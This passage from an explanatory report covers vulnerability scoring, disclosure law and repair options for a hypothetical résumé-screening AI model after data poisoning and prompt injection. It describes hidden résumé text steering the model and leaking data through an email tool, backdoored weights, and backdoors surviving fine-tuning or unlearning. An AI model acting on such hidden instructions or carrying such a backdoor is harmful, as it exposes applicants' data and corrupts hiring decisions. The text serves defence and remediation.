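Harm also depends on what the application allows the model to do. The same weakness in the supplier's language model might distort one summary in a screener that only gives scores, but expose thousands of files in a screener with a general email tool. CVSS lets each customer adjust a flaw's severity score to its own environment, though few small employers will do so. The CVSS guide advises assuming a reasonable worst-case use when scoring flaws in software libraries. For a general language model, that use might be an agent with access to a company's email. So many flaws would then get high severity scores that the scores would no longer help anyone decide what to repair first.

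CVSS has no separate measure of unfairness. An assessor could treat the wrongful rejection of an applicant as a loss of integrity, but a corrupted film recommendation would get the same score.

OWASP has proposed an AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) for agents. An early version, 0.5, rates ten properties of the agent, such as its autonomy, its access to tools and its unpredictability, at 0, 0.5 or 1 each. It then calculates

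AIVSS = (CVSS + sum of the ten ratings) ÷ 2 × T,

where T is a factor of at most 1 that reflects how far attackers are known to have developed an exploit. This takes some account of deployment, but the averaging can produce odd results. If a library bug scores 9.8 under CVSS and the screener's ten ratings add up to 2, the new score is at most 5.9, although the bug is as dangerous as before. The rating for unpredictability also describes the agent in general, not the success rate of a particular attack.

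Microsoft grades AI flaws from low to critical instead of giving them a numerical score. For prompt injection, the grade depends partly on whether the attacker can steal data or take actions without the victim doing anything. This system is easier to apply than a formula, but it also omits the attack's success rate.

A report can state how many attempts the tester made and how many succeeded. If the tester writes that 14 of 50 attempts succeeded against a named version with a given prompt, the firm can calculate that the true rate for that test is probably between 17% and 42%. It can then repeat the test after a repair.

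### Flaw reports and protection for researchers

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a broader reporting system. It covers "flaws", which include safety problems and other harmful effects as well as security vulnerabilities, so a reporter doesn't have to prove that an error is a security matter before anyone will consider it.

The first proposal is a standard report form and rules for responsible testing. The form has fields for the system's version, the circumstances, the policy that the behaviour violates and how widespread the flaw is. For the screener, "version" should cover the weights, the scoring prompt and the settings, since changing any of them could make the flaw disappear.

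Second, developers of general-purpose AI should run disclosure programmes that accept this wide range of flaws and give researchers a *safe harbour*, a promise not to sue them or close their accounts for good-faith testing. Many terms of service forbid what testers have to do, such as trying to bypass a safeguard, so a researcher who finds that a model reveals personal data may keep quiet to avoid legal trouble.

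A safe harbour needs limits because the firm can promise not to sue a tester, but it can't waive the rights of a stranger whose application she gets the screening model to reveal. The rules could require her to stop after the first successful extraction and delete what she obtained, or to use invented applications from the start.

The third proposal is a centre that passes reports to everyone affected. An attack on one language model often works on others, and the researcher can't know every company that has built a product on them. But a central list of unfixed flaws would be useful to attackers, so the centre would have to restrict who sees the details and when.

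Uptake of these proposals has been uneven. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 moves towards the third. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI*, the plan recommends a centre where operators of critical infrastructure can share information on AI threats, and encourages sharing known AI vulnerabilities through existing channels. Such a centre would mainly serve companies and agencies, and an independent researcher might still have nowhere to send a report. ETSI's standard requires a disclosure policy but no legal protection for those who use it, and the CVE Program's list of common elements doesn't include a safe harbour.

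### Reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act

Disclosure used to be mostly voluntary (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, *Get Ready*, 2026). Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of hardware and software, has required manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, and severe incidents that affect the security of their products. The Act's full technical requirements take effect in December 2027 (NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*).

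The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page sets out the deadlines:

| Report | Actively exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Full notification | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a corrective measure becoming available | Within a month |

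The manufacturer files each report once, on a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The report goes to the national incident-response team in the country where the manufacturer has its main establishment and, except in unusual circumstances, to ENISA at the same time. The national team then passes it to its counterparts in other countries where the product is available, though it can delay this on justified security grounds. The Act also requires the manufacturer to inform affected users. Small companies must also report, but the Act exempts them from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline.

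Open-source foundations that support a machine-learning library may also have reporting duties. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) says these "stewards" must report to the extent that they are involved in a product's development. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* page qualifies this duty with "once applicable", so it doesn't seem to have started at the same time as the manufacturers' duty.

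Whether an AI product falls under the Act depends on how the manufacturer supplies it. The Act covers "products with digital elements", meaning software and hardware sold in the EU, and any remote processing by the manufacturer that the product needs to work. It covers a screener that employers install on their own machines and a recruiter's phone app that relies on a model on the firm's servers. It generally doesn't cover a screener that exists only as a website, although other EU security laws may apply. It is less clear whether the Act covers a file containing only model weights, because it defines software as consisting of "computer code".

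The reporting duty also applies to products sold before the Act's main requirements take effect. The firm therefore can't claim an exemption because of its screener's age, as it might for a time under the AI Act.

Even for a covered product, most vulnerabilities don't trigger a report, because the Act requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw without the system owner's permission. If a researcher demonstrates a leak on a test system with the firm's permission, the firm should repair it but has no exploitation to report. If criminals use the PDF bug to break into an employer's installed screener, the 24-hour reporting period begins when the firm becomes aware of the break-in. An intruder who puts backdoored weights on the firm's download server may cause a severe incident before anyone uses the backdoor's trigger.

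Hidden text in a job applicant's résumé is a borderline case. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, which is broad enough to include a model's tendency to follow hidden instructions. On that reading, one clearly documented instance could oblige the firm to report within a day. On a narrower reading, the applicant has gamed a hiring process without breaching the product's security. The argument for reporting is much stronger if the hidden text extracts someone else's data.

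The deadline for the final report is also hard to apply to a model. Under the Act, the report is due within 14 days after a corrective or "mitigating" measure becomes available. A corrective measure for general susceptibility to prompt injection may never become available. Removing the screener's email tool could count as mitigating and start the 14 days, even though the model would still follow the next hidden instruction.

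## Can a trained model be patched?

When someone finds a bug in the PDF library that the résumé screener uses, the firm installs the corrected release. A flaw in the weights may have no corrected release, so ETSI requires developers to provide security updates "where possible" and to have contingency plans for reducing the risk where they can't. ETSI only recommends repeating the security tests after a major update.

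### Who has to provide updates, and for how long

ETSI sets no minimum support period, so a developer could stop repairing a model after a year and argue that further updates weren't possible. It has firmer rules on informing people, requiring deployers to tell end-users before updating a model and to explain security updates in an accessible way. Recruiters who use a model to score applicants, for example, need this notice because a score of 70 may not mean the same thing after an update.

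The Cyber Resilience Act is stricter for the products it covers, such as a screener that employers install on their own machines. Under Article 13, the support period "shall be at least five years", or the expected period of use if that is shorter (European Union, 2024). According to the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, manufacturers should supply security updates free of charge and without delay. Five years covers ten half-yearly versions of the screener. The supplier of the underlying language model may withdraw the model long before the five years end, and the firm would still have to deal with the model's flaws.

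According to the recitals, manufacturers should also supply security updates separately from new functions "where technically feasible", so that customers needn't accept unwanted changes to get a repair. Programmers do this routinely with code, but it is much harder with weights, because training that removes a backdoor may also change how the screener ranks nurses. The firm can come close to a security-only update by retraining on the old data without the false records and saving new hiring outcomes for the next regular update.

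The European Union suggests that manufacturers consider releasing a product's source code when support ends, so that others can keep repairing it. The screener's code would be of little use without the weights. Retraining it would also require the job applications, which the firm can't hand out.

An installed screener can fall under both the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act, whose main duties for it also start in December 2027. According to the recitals, a high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, as far as the manufacturer's EU declaration of conformity covers them. To qualify, the firm has to assess not only ordinary software risks but also data poisoning, adversarial attacks and, where relevant, risks to fundamental rights.

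The firm generally follows the AI Act's assessment procedure. But if the Cyber Resilience Act classes a product as "important" or "critical" and the AI Act would let the provider assess it, the product's cybersecurity goes through the Cyber Resilience Act's procedures. The AI Act allows self-assessment for recruitment systems, and a résumé screener is unlikely to count as important or critical, so one internal assessment could probably serve both laws.

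### Why a change of weights is hard to contain

A toy screener shows how a software patch differs from a change of weights. It gives applicants 4 points for each year of experience and 2 for each page of their résumé:

score = 4 × years + 2 × pages.

An applicant with 5 years' experience pads his résumé to 15 pages and gets 50 points, although recruiters think he deserves 25. A programmer could add a rule that sends any résumé of more than ten pages to a recruiter unscored. All other résumés would keep their scores.

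If the firm instead trains the model on the corrected example, both weights change, each in proportion to its input. The smallest change that gives him 25 points is to 3.5 points per year and 0.5 per page:

3.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 15 = 25.

But an applicant with 12 years' experience and a two-page résumé now gets 43 points instead of 52, though nobody had questioned her score.

In a larger model, one training step on a corrected example x changes the output for another input x′ by roughly

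−η × ∇f(x′) · ∇L(x),

where η is the learning rate and the two gradients show how the output for x′ and the error on x depend on the weights. The change is zero only if the gradients are perpendicular. That is rare in a language model, which uses many of the same weights for every résumé.

Software patches can also have unexpected effects, especially in a library that many programs share. But a programmer can usually find the code that calls the changed part and concentrate the tests there. Some developers freeze a model's original weights and train a small add-on. The add-on is easy to remove later, but while it is in place, it is part of every calculation and can affect every score.

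### Poison from three updates ago

In October 2026, the screener's firm discovers that a recruitment agency falsified 40 hiring outcomes. The false records entered the training data in September 2025, three updates ago. The firm first has to work out which versions they could have affected.

| Version | Trained on the false records? | Other routes for the poison |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (March 2025) | Not as far as anyone knows | None known |
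| 6 (September 2025) | Yes | None needed |
| 7 (March 2026) | If the firm reused old records | Weights inherited from version 6; outcomes for people whom version 6 ranked |
| 8 (September 2026) | If the firm reused old records | Weights inherited from version 7; outcomes for people whom versions 6 and 7 ranked |

Versions 7 and 8 inherited weights only if the firm trained each version from the previous one instead of starting again from the supplier's model. To find out which it did, the firm needs the records that Megas and colleagues recommend preserving after an incident, including the date of each training run, the settings and the version of the data. Without these records, it has to treat every version since September 2025 as poisoned.

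The route through later outcomes is easy to overlook because the outcome records are true, but version 6's rankings influenced who got an interview. Deleting the 40 false records doesn't supply the missing outcomes of better applicants whom version 6 ranked low.

Version 5 may also have been trained on false records, because the agency could have started introducing them earlier, a few at a time. The firm should check its older outcomes against payroll data before relying on that version.

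### A filter or an earlier version

The quickest remedy is a filter outside the model. Within hours, the firm can write code that deletes the agency's name before the model reads a résumé, or that sends the agency's candidates to recruiters unscored. Deleting the name works only if the model reacts to the name and not to the agency's template or stock phrases. Sending candidates to recruiters is safer, but it creates extra work and may delay honest applicants. Neither filter removes what version 8 learned, and the agency could evade both by trading under another name.

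Restoring version 5 removes the poisoned weights from service, and it can take less than an hour if the firm kept a copy. Megas and colleagues recommend protected, regularly tested backups of validated models, clean training datasets and configuration files. Model backups need little storage, since ten versions of a model with 8 billion two-byte weights take up 160 gigabytes. A firm that rents its model may be unable to restore an old version if the supplier has withdrawn it.

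ETSI recommends that deployers ensure they can restore a "known good state" but doesn't define "good". In practice, the term often means that nobody has found a fault yet. The firm also has to restore the old scoring prompt and software, because nobody has tested version 5 with version 8's prompt.

Going back to version 5 also undoes 18 months of improvements. The older model may again favour long résumés, or accept a class of licence that no longer qualifies applicants to drive a lorry. It may also retain traces of applications that the firm has since deleted at the applicants' request. Megas and colleagues advise testing earlier models regularly for drift and other degradation, so that a firm knows before an emergency whether it can still use them.

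They also recommend checking restored models for residual poisoning before declaring that normal service has resumed, but only for AI that organisations use to defend their networks. For securing other AI systems, they write in the same entry that "Standard cybersecurity practices apply". A standard check would compare the backup's hash with the recorded one, and a model poisoned before the firm saved it would pass.

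### Further training

The firm could instead fine-tune version 8 on the 40 corrected outcomes and other clean records. *Adversarial training* goes further by searching for inputs that fool the current model and training it to handle them correctly:

minimise over w: Σᵢ max over δ of L(f(xᵢ + δ, w), yᵢ).

Here δ is any change the attacker is allowed to make to application xᵢ, such as adding hidden text or an agency's name to a résumé. Each training step includes a search for a successful attack, so a ten-step search means training takes roughly ten times as much computation.

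Fine-tuning on clean records does not reliably remove a backdoor. Training changes weights in response to errors, and a backdoored model makes few extra errors on applications that don't contain the trigger, so fine-tuning does little to weaken the link between trigger and response. Adversarial training can help if testers find the trigger, but if they guess it only roughly, the model may learn to ignore their guesses and still respond to the real phrase.

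The poisoning experiments give mixed evidence, since later clean training weakened one of Souly and colleagues' backdoors but didn't remove the one that Hu and colleagues planted. If each clean update preserves a share d of the backdoor's effect, the share left after k updates is

dᵏ.

Two clean updates would leave 25% of the poison's effect if d = 0.5, but about 90% if d = 0.95. The firm can't assume that versions 7 and 8 diluted the poison unless it measures the effect in each.

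Fine-tuning can also cause *regressions*, meaning that the model gets worse at something it used to do well. An average can hide them, because

change in accuracy = (errors fixed − errors introduced) ÷ number of tests.

If accuracy on 1,000 test applications rises from 90% to 90.5%, the new version may have fixed five errors and introduced none, or fixed 45 and introduced 40. The firm needs to compare the versions application by application and look for a pattern in the new errors.

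Errors that affect small groups are harder to detect. If only ten of the 1,000 applications come from nurses, and the new version wrongly scores 20% of nurses, the chance that all ten get the right score is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A repair for drivers' applications therefore needs a test set with plenty of applications from other occupations.

### Unlearning

*Machine unlearning* tries to remove the influence of chosen records from existing weights without a full retraining. The strict standard for success is that nobody could distinguish the result from a model that had never learned from those records. Most methods for large models only approximate this. A simple one changes the weights from w to

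w + η∇L_forget − ηλ∇L_keep,

where L_forget is the error on the records to be forgotten, L_keep is the error on a sample of the others, and λ sets how strongly to protect what the model should keep. The method needs only a few passes over a small amount of data, so the firm might finish in a day.

The first gradient term increases the error on the false records, and nothing in the formula stops the increase at the right point. If the firm raises the error too far, the model may learn to reject the agency's candidates, including the good ones. The right stopping point is the score that a model trained without the records would give, but the firm can know that score exactly only by training such a model.

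Unlearning also requires a complete list of the records to forget, because any left off the list may be enough to keep a backdoor working. The true but skewed outcomes from versions 6 and 7 wouldn't appear on a list of false records.

It is also doubtful that the effect lasts. Researchers have brought back supposedly forgotten material by briefly training a language model on related text, and in some cases just by storing the weights at lower precision. This is a serious weakness for a screener that the firm fine-tunes twice a year, since the next update could restore the suppressed material.

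The firm can make exact unlearning cheaper if it plans for it. One design divides the training data into 20 parts, trains a separate small model on each and averages their scores. To forget a record, the firm retrains only the model that used it. If it scatters 40 false records at random, however, they will affect about

20 × (1 − 0.95⁴⁰) ≈ 17

of the 20 models. If the firm keeps each agency's records together, they will affect only one. The disadvantage is that with 20,000 records in total, each model learns from just 1,000 and will probably be less accurate.

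### Retraining from clean data

The most thorough remedy is to fine-tune the supplier's original model again without the known false records. Version 9 would then learn nothing directly from the 40 falsified outcomes, and the firm could prove this with a complete training record. Undiscovered false records would remain, as would the skewed selection. To reduce the skew, the firm could leave out that agency's outcomes since September 2025, or rely more on outcomes from applicants whom employers interviewed regardless of score.

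The firm can do this because fine-tuning takes relatively little computation. Three passes over 20,000 applications of 1,000 tokens each come to 60 million tokens. If the supplier trained the original model on two trillion tokens, repeating that training would take about 33,000 times as much computation. When the poison is in the supplier's web text, the firm therefore has to wait for the supplier, change to another model or rely on other defences.

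Because two training runs rarely produce the same weights, version 9 may also have new errors unrelated to the poison. The times below are rough estimates for a firm that already has the tools and backups it needs, and they exclude testing.

| Remedy | Time and cost | What it leaves behind | Main side effect | Does it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside filter | Hours; cheap | All the poisoned weights | Delays for honest applicants | Until someone gets past it |
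| Earlier version | Under an hour; cheap | Any earlier, undetected poison | Old flaws return | Until an update reuses the false records |
| Fine-tuning or adversarial training | Days; moderate, more with attack searches | Possibly the backdoor | Regressions anywhere | Mixed evidence |
| Approximate unlearning | About a day; moderate | Records missing from the list, skewed outcomes | Overcorrection and regressions | Doubtful after further training |
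| Retraining from clean data | Days for fine-tuning; prohibitive for the supplier's model | Undetected false records, skewed outcomes | A new model with new errors | Yes, for the removed records |

The firm could combine the remedies by sending the agency's candidates to recruiters today, restoring version 5 if it passes a test on recent applications, and later replacing that version with a retrained version 9. Megas and colleagues describe a similar range of recovery options, from restoring data to going back to an older version and, in the most complicated cases, retraining completely.

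Such remedies would belong under the "Resolve" headings in prEN 18282, but CEN and CENELEC devote less than a page to each.

### What to test again

The filter doesn't change the weights, so earlier tests of the model still apply. The firm mainly has to check that the filter catches the agency's résumés and lets others through. Each of the other remedies changes which weights are in use, so the firm needs to retest accuracy, resistance to injection and leakage of training data. NIST suggests in its overlay outline that an organisation set quality metrics, including resilience against known types of attack, and not deploy a model that doesn't meet them.

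A direct test for this poison is to score the same résumé with and without the agency's name. If the firm does this for 200 résumés and the differences have a standard deviation of 5 points, the average difference has a standard error of

5 ÷ √200 ≈ 0.35.

An average advantage of one point would therefore stand out. The firm should run the test on versions 5 to 8 and on the repaired model. If version 5 also favours the agency, the poisoning probably began earlier than the firm thought, although a real difference in how the agency's candidates had performed could also explain this.

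### Models that keep learning

The screener changes twice a year, so the firm can test each version before release. A model that learns after every hiring outcome has no fixed version to approve. If it receives 50 outcomes a day and a full set of tests takes a week, it will have changed 350 times before the results arrive.

The simplest solution is to let a copy learn while a tested version serves employers, and to replace that version only after the copy passes. This gives up some of the speed that was the reason for continual learning. If the live model has to learn, the firm can approve the learning procedure and set limits on its results. For example, it could require

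|f(x, wₜ) − f(x, w₀)| ≤ 5

for each of 500 saved applications, where w₀ is the last approved set of weights and wₜ is today's. If any score moves further, the model stops learning and the firm restores w₀.

The model's score must be compared with the approved version's, not the previous day's. A score that rises by 0.1 points a day would stay within a daily limit of 0.5 points but gain 18 points in six months. Comparing with the approved version can still miss a backdoor.

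The firm also needs model snapshots that it can restore. Daily snapshots of 16 gigabytes each take up about 2.9 terabytes over six months, which is manageable. The log should record which snapshot produced each score, or nobody will be able to tell which applicants a poisoned version affected.

NIST also warns that uncontrolled repeated updates could make a model unavailable to its users. Limiting how often the model updates reduces this risk and also slows poisoning.

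### Weights that anyone can download

A developer that has published a model's weights can't recall them. It can release a better version but can't make anyone use it. ETSI acknowledges that some of its provisions for developers are "less applicable" to AI systems that use open-source models.

The outside filter is the weakest remedy here because anyone who runs the model can leave it out, and someone who wants to exploit the flaw will. Even a repair to the weights isn't permanent, because a user can fine-tune the repaired model again or go back to the old file.

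The developer can still publish a warning with the hashes of the affected files and a link to a replacement. It can also remove the old files from its own page and ask other sites to do the same. These steps protect careful users but don't stop an attacker who wants the flawed version.

Employers that installed the screener are easier to reach because the firm knows who they are. The firm could build in a licence check that stops old versions from running, but a fault in that check, or in the server behind it, could shut down the screener for all 30 employers on a closing date. A contract that requires employers to install security updates within, say, two weeks carries less risk, although the firm depends on them to do it.

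### When a change needs a fresh assessment

Under control CM-04, "Impact Analyses", NIST asks organisations to analyse changes throughout the life cycle. The outline extends this analysis to infrastructure, machine-learning software and data pipelines, and covers effects on security, privacy, the model's behaviour and overall risk. It includes small changes because even these could introduce bias or drift. NIST planned to publish a full draft of the overlay by mid-2026, but on 20 October its project page still offered only the January outline.

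Under the AI Act, a change to a high-risk system is a *substantial modification* if the provider didn't plan for it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The system then needs a new conformity assessment. For systems that keep learning, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

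This is a different test from the one for systems already on the market when the duties begin, which depends on significant changes in design. Applied to the screener, the rule on substantial modification might work out as follows:

- *A regular half-yearly update* probably isn't substantial if the firm described the procedure and its limits in the initial assessment and the new version stays within them.
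- *Emergency unlearning* could be substantial if the firm never planned for it and accuracy falls below the required level.
- *Restoring version 5* brings back a model that the firm has already assessed, but changes in the law or in the applicants may mean that it no longer complies.
- *Using the screener to choose employees for dismissal* changes its intended purpose, even if nobody touches the weights.

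These are interpretations of the definition, and a regulator could disagree, particularly about what counts as planned. The definition also gives the firm a reason to plan its repairs early. If the initial assessment covers filters, restoration and retraining, along with the tests for each, the firm can act quickly after an attack without first deciding whether the repair triggers a new assessment. Otherwise, the firm might hesitate to repair a poisoned model because of the paperwork.

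An impact analysis under CM-04 can supply the evidence for the legal decision. If it shows that the new version makes more errors for nurses, the firm has a reason to ask whether the system still complies.

### Can other defences replace a repair?

One reply to these difficulties is that a firm often doesn't need to repair the weights. Companies already isolate unpatchable old software from the network to protect it. A system that screens applications but can't send email can't leak them by email, even if hidden text misleads its model. CEN and CENELEC define impact limits as measures that support "continued operation of the AI system" within acceptable risk levels, which assumes that some attacks will succeed.

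The European Union accepts a similar approach in the recitals to the Cyber Resilience Act. If an essential requirement is incompatible with the nature of a product, the manufacturer can justify leaving it out, but should use other means to deal with any risk it has identified. The recitals' examples include limiting the product to trusted environments and informing users about the risk.

Layers can reduce the harm a great deal. If 20% of attempts get past the filter, the backdoor then works 90% of the time, and recruiters miss 30% of the inflated scores, the chance that an attempt succeeds is

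0.2 × 0.9 × 0.3 ≈ 5%.

With no other defences, a repair that cut the backdoor's success rate from 90% to 10% would leave a 10% chance of a successful attack. In this invented example, the two outer layers reduce the risk more than the repair does. The calculation assumes that the layers fail independently, but they may not, because wording that gets a résumé past the filter may also impress a recruiter.

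Workarounds also add up. If the firm deals with ten flaws by adding ten filters, and each wrongly stops 1% of honest applicants independently of the others, together they stop

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10%.

At some point, a tested new model costs less than the old one with all its exceptions.

An outer layer of ordinary code works best against flaws it can recognise, such as a forbidden email or a résumé of 15 pages. It works much less well against the agency's data poisoning once the bias spreads beyond one agency's name. A score of 78 that should have been 71 breaks no rule, so the layer cannot correct it without an independent way to judge the applicant. Recruiters would have to read the applications themselves until the firm had retrained the model.
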